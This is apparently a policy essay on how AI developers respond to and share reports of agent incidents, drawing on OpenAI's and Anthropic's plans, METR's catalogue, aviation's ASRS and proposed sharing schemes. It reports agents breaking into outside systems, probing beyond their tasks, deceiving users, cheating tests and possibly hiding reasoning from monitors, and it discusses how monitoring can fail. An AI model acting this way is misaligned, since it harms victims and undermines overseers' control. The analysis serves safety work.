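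| OpenAI: incident response | Aims at unclear responsibility | Partly, from the dates of later notices |
| Anthropic: no live internet in internal evaluations | Removes one condition and leaves the models' tendencies alone | Only from inside, as METR's team there might |

OpenAI's new security design assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service, and puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work. This is double-loop learning about security, and the controls should help regardless of what a model is trying to do. Later disclosures do not show whether the design works, because they cover cases, such as the Medicare breach, that happened before it.

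**Monitoring.** OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations of its frontier models. The system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule is probably the most valuable item in the plan, because in June the on-call staff could let the run continue without proving anything. Its weakness is that a tired responder may dismiss an alert about hacking as "false" during a hacking test because hacking is expected there. OpenAI should rule out that reading in writing. In August, OpenAI was still developing a mechanism to end a test when nobody answers the page.

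**Alignment.** OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had both increased during training that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Its plan adds training against such behaviour and thresholds for intervening during a training run, but OpenAI has not published the thresholds. The plan includes no step for finding and withdrawing impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but they are an obvious place to start looking for impossible tasks.

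Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". This is a little unfair as a description of the new pausing rule, but it fits the alignment measures better, many of which OpenAI says were in development well before the incident. In the plan, OpenAI does not question how persistent the models should be, perhaps because persistence also makes them useful to customers.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed the release of Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices. Mowshowitz notes that at least one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July was an Astra-class model, though not the version meant for release. In UK AISI's October scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to attack outsiders more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's suspicion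 that the scenarios were fake may have inflated its rate, but the result doesn't show an improvement.

**Incident response.** OpenAI promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides matters such as pausing work or notifying affected parties. This addresses the organisational failure most directly, but the plan, as published, mostly described documents still to be written. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, and it took another 15 days to tell Services Australia, so the plan had evidently not yet changed how it handled notifications. It is easier to hold OpenAI to its later promise of immediate notice, because victims can compare the dates.

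Anthropic's suspension of live internet access is simpler, and probably more reliable while it lasts, because a model that cannot reach a police website cannot send it a false tip, whatever the model believes about its surroundings. But the suspension covers only internal evaluations, and some of the unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October came from internal use. It also would not have prevented the attack during UK AISI's test. Customers use Anthropic's models online, so the company will eventually have to test them there again, and it should set the conditions for doing so now.

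It is too early to judge the results. If an Anthropic agent had sent another false tip on 15 October, and the company took as long to notice as it did in the Philadelphia case, it would not find out until 26 December.

### Turning an incident into a test

After fixing a bug, software engineers often add a regression test, which recreates the conditions that caused it and runs on every new version to check that the bug has not returned. Developers can do much the same after an agent incident by keeping a simulated replay of it, deciding in advance what counts as a failure, and running the replay many times on each new model.

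OpenAI built a test of this kind from the Hugging Face incident, measuring how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and scaffolding of the commercial ChatGPT. The improvement came from the set-up around the model, so the tendency can return when researchers run the model without it, as they did in July. An obvious next step would be to use similar instructions in research tests, but the plan does not mention this.

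The test should grade severity as well as count failures, because the total can stay flat while serious failures increase. When OpenAI reviewed one of the relevant training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low rate of attempted attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 of UK AISI's simulated runs, but a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, about 100 of a developer's 10,000 agents would attempt an attack.

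The bigger difficulty comes when a developer trains a model on the same test. Suppose the developer rewards the model for good behaviour in a thousand replays of the Hugging Face attack, until it stops attacking. The model may have learned not to break into other people's systems, or only to behave well when it finds a message board on a package server. The score would be the same in both cases, but the narrower lesson may not help if the next incident involves a payment or a government form. Later models may recognise the scenario even without this training, because the incident reports are public and will probably end up in their training data.

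Training can also remove the evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI plans to use automated graders to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, and to rely on monitors that read the models' reasoning. The plan does not specify whether the graders will read that reasoning too. If they do, a model may learn to continue its attacks but stop writing about them, as models did with cheating in the research by Baker and others. The test score would then improve and the monitor would flag fewer problems, while the danger remained.

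Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some versions of the test out of training, as Anthropic did with its test of biased reasoning. These versions should differ in substance from the ones used in training, with a different kind of target and a different reason for overstepping. An outside evaluator could hold some of them so that the training team never sees them. Developers should also record how often the model recognises the scenario as a test. If the model attacks less often but recognises the test more often, they have not shown that it is safer, and they need to look for the same behaviour in the logs of real work. Developers can still use a test that has gone into training to check whether an old fault has come back, but they should no longer count a good score on it as evidence for releasing a model.

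## Sharing reports and near misses across companies

An organisation can learn from an incident while others remain exposed to the same failure. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended dangerously close to a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash helped bring about the confidential reporting system that American aviation still uses, and at least one proposal for AI agents is modelled on that system.

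AI companies are not much better at sharing reports than airlines were in 1974. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May 2026, but there is no public sign that other developers heard about it before August.

### Where incident collections get their entries

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and most of its entries are based on news stories. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system, and it ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. Its founder, writing for the database, argues that companies keep making the same mistakes because they have no collective memory of AI failures.

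The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds reports of harm in reputable news outlets. MITRE has run a more private scheme since 2024, in which organisations submit incidents and trusted contributors receive anonymised versions. The scheme grew out of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it is probably better suited to incidents where an agent is hijacked than to those where an agent oversteps on its own.

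METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 incidents it collected for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR took 18 from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it and 24 from public documents. Companies gave METR the other two anonymously.

| Collection | Source of entries | What it can show about agents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly based on news | Harm that victims or journalists noticed | Logs, reasoning, and anything that stayed inside a company |
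| OECD monitor | News stories | Which harms get press coverage, and where | Much the same, plus most near misses |
| MITRE's scheme | Confidential submissions | Attacks on systems in use | Outsiders cannot see the reports |
| METR's catalogue | Its own tests, company documents, two private reports | How agents overreach and deceive | How often they do so |

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR has full transcripts of its own tests, but the public documents often contain very little detail.

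The catalogue is not a representative sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google or Meta, although both gave METR access to their models. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worst.

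No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that did so would be much less likely to appear in a list of known incidents. METR can't rule out far more severe cases that companies missed or did not report.

The catalogue is more useful for recognising patterns. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A developer can act on the first finding straight away by watching its agents more closely when they are stuck.

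### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

Suppose that a developer improves its monitoring between one year and the next. The figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 80 |
| Share the developer detects | 20% | 60% |
| Incidents detected | 20 | 48 |
| Share of those it reports | 50% | 50% |
| Incidents reported | 10 | 24 |

The public count more than doubles even though the number of incidents falls by a fifth. A journalist comparing the two totals would conclude that the developer's agents had become more dangerous, and the developer's managers would learn that better monitoring brings bad publicity.

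Dividing the count of reports by both percentages would correct it, but the percentages are hard to estimate. Ten reports divided by 0.2 and then by 0.5 gives 100 incidents, and 24 divided by 0.6 and then by 0.5 gives 80.

Unannounced drills give an estimate of the detection rate. If staff stage 50 harmless incidents and the monitors catch ten, the rate is about 20 per cent, though real incidents may be harder to spot. Another method compares two separate searches of the same logs. Suppose the first search finds 30 incidents and the second finds 24, including 12 of the first 30. The second search found 40 per cent of the known incidents, so its 24 are probably about 40 per cent of the total, which would be 60. The true total is probably higher, because both searches will tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents.

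An outside auditor can estimate the reporting rate by sampling the company's internal incident records and checking how many it reported. The company should also publish how many tasks its agents completed. If they completed one million in the first year and four million in the second, the incident rate in this invented example fell from 100 per million tasks to 20. Totals should count each incident on the date it happened, since a company that searches its old logs may report five years' worth of incidents in a month.

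A study that samples ordinary work avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for sessions in which a coding agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. It found severe cases in 1.9 per cent of 4,990 sessions from one collection and 0.0 per cent of 3,671 sessions from another. The first rate amounts to about 95 sessions, more than twice the number of incidents in METR's catalogue. Neither rate can be generalised to all coding agents, but both are more informative than a count of incidents alone.

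### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can punish them, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
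2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter if something is unclear.
3. They return the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and remove other details that could identify anyone.
4. If the hazard is pressing, NASA sends an alert to whoever can deal with it, such as the FAA or an airport. It also keeps a public database of reports and publishes a monthly newsletter.

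ASRS gives limited protection to people who file reports. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other recent violation. ASRS does not protect the pilot against a lawsuit by a passenger.

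*Flight recorders without immunity*, a post by the AI company TinyFish, says ASRS has received more than a million reports without a breach of a reporter's identity. Pilots have a strong reason to file, since proof that they did may save their licence. But as with the AI collections, people choose what to report, so NASA warns against using ASRS totals to measure how common a hazard is.

### What goes wrong in cybersecurity's sharing centres

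ISACs and similar bodies exchange warnings continuously, often while an attack is still going on. An AI centre could inherit several of their weaknesses.

Members can benefit without contributing. The US government runs an automated exchange through which companies and agencies can send each other signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. But the signs shared come mainly from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

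Centres also depend on money and legal protection that governments can withdraw. CIS's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes a centre starting again after losing its federal funding. The Department of Homeland Security set up a new council for discussions with industry without the liability protection that the previous council had offered. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre, says in its *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that companies had relied on that protection to speak candidly.

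The White House called for an ISAC for AI in 2025, but it has been slow to appear. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office share responsibility for it. In February 2026 a senior CISA official could not give a completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

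In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, signed an agreement to share safety information. Six of them are piloting it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum limits sharing to flaws (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities. It reports concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe them.

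None of the three categories is specifically about agents that overstep their authority, although the one for dangerous capabilities includes autonomy. The agreement had been in place for 16 months when OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to search for escapes. A fourth category for control incidents and near misses would be an obvious addition.

### What would work among a handful of developers

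The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that follows aviation most closely. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia started, put it forward. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example and proposes confidential reports, shared analysis and neutral governance.

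Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report unauthorised access to other people's systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their remedy within 90. Under one clause, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation "does not remove the duty to report it". Anthropic first gave that explanation for its July incidents.

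A neutral recipient for reports is as useful in AI as in aviation, but SAFE may struggle to be one. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents' break-ins preceded the proposal, do not belong to the alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, raises the problem of one company largely directing a consortium. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation in September may help, but a developer would still be wary of sending its worst failures to a body in which suppliers and competitors have seats. A public agency with no power to punish would be a better recipient.

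Removing names from reports will not conceal developers' identities well. Four companies took part in METR's report, so a reader guessing at random which one supplied an anonymous incident would be right a quarter of the time. Any detail about the model or the test would improve the odds. Pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are harder to identify because there are hundreds of thousands of others. Developers should assume that readers will recognise them, and they need limits on how others may use a report more than they need anonymity.

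Anonymity is more realistic for deployers, because there are thousands of them. It could also help employees. ASRS takes reports from individual pilots, whereas SAFE is designed around organisations. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Someone at OpenAI who had seen the message board in May could have used one, although the company might have identified them if only a few people knew about the board.

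**Published alerts** are the easiest feature to copy from cybersecurity. For example, the alert "Agents in hacking tests have reached the internet through a software package server; check your logs for this" would have revealed no trade secrets. If other developers had received it in early June, they could have checked their test environments a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A neutral body could send such an alert within a day, long before anyone understood the cause.

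### Candour, liability and safe harbours

Developers have a reason not to share candid reports, because anyone suing them could use the reports as well. The Frontier Model Forum points out that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear that it will bring penalties or lawsuits.

The SAFE alliance offers no safe harbour and is relying instead on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing intelligence. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is more plausible for companies that want to warn others about an intruder than for a developer whose own agent caused the intrusion.

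A safe harbour is a legal promise that a timely, candid report will not be used against the organisation that made it, or will reduce its penalty. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements to encourage early reporting. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. The deposit would need no new law, but only a large sum would matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

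#### What US law protects now

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest American model. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing signs of a cyber threat if the company followed the statute's rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, sharing threat information also does not break antitrust law, and the public cannot obtain the shared information through disclosure requests. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that a company does not lose its legal privilege by sharing.

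The law would cover only part of a report on an agent. It does not specifically mention AI, and the government's exchange defines an indicator as something observable that suggests an attack. The network addresses an agent used in a break-in would probably qualify, but the agent's written reasoning, or an account of how training shaped the agent, might well not. Other developers could learn most from the reasoning and the training account.

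The protections are also temporary. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps them in force until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A developer can't plan a reporting programme around protections that may lapse every few months.

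#### Whether immunity shields negligence

Critics of safe harbours worry that a careless company could run its agents without monitoring, report the damage and escape the consequences. Congress faced this objection in 2015. Under a version of the bill reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, courts did not have to dismiss cases involving gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The enacted section has no such exception. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it also creates no duty to share information or warn anyone.

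The objection is fairly weak against the 2015 law, which shields companies from liability for sharing information about a failure, but not for the failure itself. If an agent broke into a hospital, the hospital could still sue over the break-in. The objection is much stronger against any scheme that cancelled the developer's liability for the incident, since the hospital would then bear the cost of the developer's carelessness.

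A safe harbour for agent incidents should therefore be about as narrow as the one in aviation:

- The developer has to report within ten days of first seeing the evidence.
- The regulator waives or reduces its fine and cannot use the report as evidence, but can use facts it finds elsewhere.
- Victims keep their right to prompt notice and to compensation.
- Nobody gets protection for deliberate concealment, gross negligence or a repeat of a failure they had promised to fix.

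On these terms, OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its package server in early July 2026 without giving a regulator evidence against itself. Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in a week later. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach on the day it wrote to Services Australia, the report would have come too late, because the company had documented the breach 29 days earlier.

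It is uncertain whether this would produce more reports. Pilots fear the FAA, but developers may fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than fines, and a narrow safe harbour does little to protect them from either. GovAI is right to suggest a trial scheme. The regulator could run it for two years and then have an auditor compare the reports with the developers' internal records, to check whether developers had reported more candidly or just filed more reports.

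### Whether agent failures can have numbers

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, JFrog fixed nine flaws with CVE numbers in Artifactory after the incident, and the official records credit eight of them to OpenAI researchers. A hospital that runs Artifactory can look up the nine numbers and install the update, but it has no equivalent way to look up what the agents did, such as recruiting one another or attacking outsiders to learn how a test was scored.

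CVE numbers work because a software flaw normally belongs to particular versions of a product, behaves the same way each time and disappears when someone patches it. An agent failure may appear in two runs out of a hundred, in models from several developers, and only with certain instructions or tools. Developers can seldom remove it with a patch. More training may make it rarer, but it can return in the next model.

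The AI Incident Database does number its entries, but each number refers to an event. Cybersecurity also has a catalogue called Common Weakness Enumeration, which numbers types of mistake that programmers make in many products, and this is a better model. A number could refer to a behaviour under stated conditions, with a record of how often each model showed it. UK AISI's findings on Mythos 5 and other models would fill in such a record like this:

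| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tries to deliver malicious code to someone outside a hacking exercise |
| Conditions | Simulated exercise with a permitted target, after several failed attempts |
| Rates | Claude Mythos 5: 60% of 500 runs. GPT-6 Astra: 32% of 300. Claude Opus 5.5: none of 300 |
| Known real case | UK AISI's test, July 2026 |
| What reduces it | Restricted internet access; in replays, an explicit ban |
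| Status | Open. Anthropic's newer models do it less in tests, but more often suspect a test |

The record has no field for marking a behaviour as fixed, but it would still help a deployer choose between two models or an investigator find out whether anyone had seen the behaviour before.

Someone would have to assign the numbers. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected. They point out that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, although other developers' models may have it too. The centre could give the behaviour a number when it passes on the report.

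Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which has been applied to every entry. For example, an agent that impersonates a maintainer to get its code accepted could be classified as deception or hacking. A small catalogue of perhaps thirty frequent behaviours, with cross-references, would be more useful than a complete one that nobody applied consistently. The catalogue should leave out the exact test prompts, since developers could train on them and attackers could reuse them.

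### Reports from deployers and the public

Most of these schemes are built around a few large developers, but many failures happen where no developer is watching. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. They are especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a worm that adapts as it copies itself from one device to the next. Only the people running the agent, the company renting them the computers and the victims could report an attack like that.

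The web design company whose agent deleted a customer's database has logs that other deployers could learn from, but it is a small business with an angry customer and no legal duty to report. SAFE's draft lists nine categories of evidence for members to preserve, including prompts, tool calls and permissions. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* warns that such a list also determines which events an institution can recognise. If a scheme accepted only reports with full logs, most would come from companies that already manage their agents well.

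The neutral body should accept a report that takes five minutes to complete, covering what the agent did, whether it has stopped, which product it was and how to reach the reporter. It can ask for logs if the case looks new or serious. Agent software could include a button that saves the relevant records and lets the user remove private information before sending them. Matias and Zhang similarly want infrastructure that makes reporting easier.

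Members of the public notice incidents that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But outsiders usually have no logs and may not know that an agent was involved. The maintainer of the software project that Mythos 5 attacked saw only some unusually insistent contributors. A public channel will therefore collect mistaken reports, duplicates and complaints about ordinary software, which someone has to sort.

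CSET proposed combining three channels in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which it wrote before any American state had a reporting law for frontier models:

- **Mandatory:** organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- **Voluntary:** organisations and individuals can report incidents that the law does not cover.
- **Citizen:** the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they see.

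CSET drew on other sectors, including health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It therefore wants one authority to list the minimum facts every report must include, and agencies can adapt that list to their own fields.

Combining the channels makes sense because each misses different incidents. A law can compel a developer to report a serious break-in but won't cover the web design company. Citizens can report a false form on a public website, but not an escape that a safeguard blocked inside a laboratory. The channels still need some separation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report, so a voluntary report about a near miss should not go automatically to a regulator.

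Overlap between the channels would indicate how many incidents developers miss or withhold. If citizens reported 40 agent break-ins in a year and developers had already reported only four of them, developers would be missing or withholding about nine in ten of the break-ins that outsiders notice. The bodies running the channels would have to record dates, targets and network addresses in the same way to recognise two reports of the same incident.
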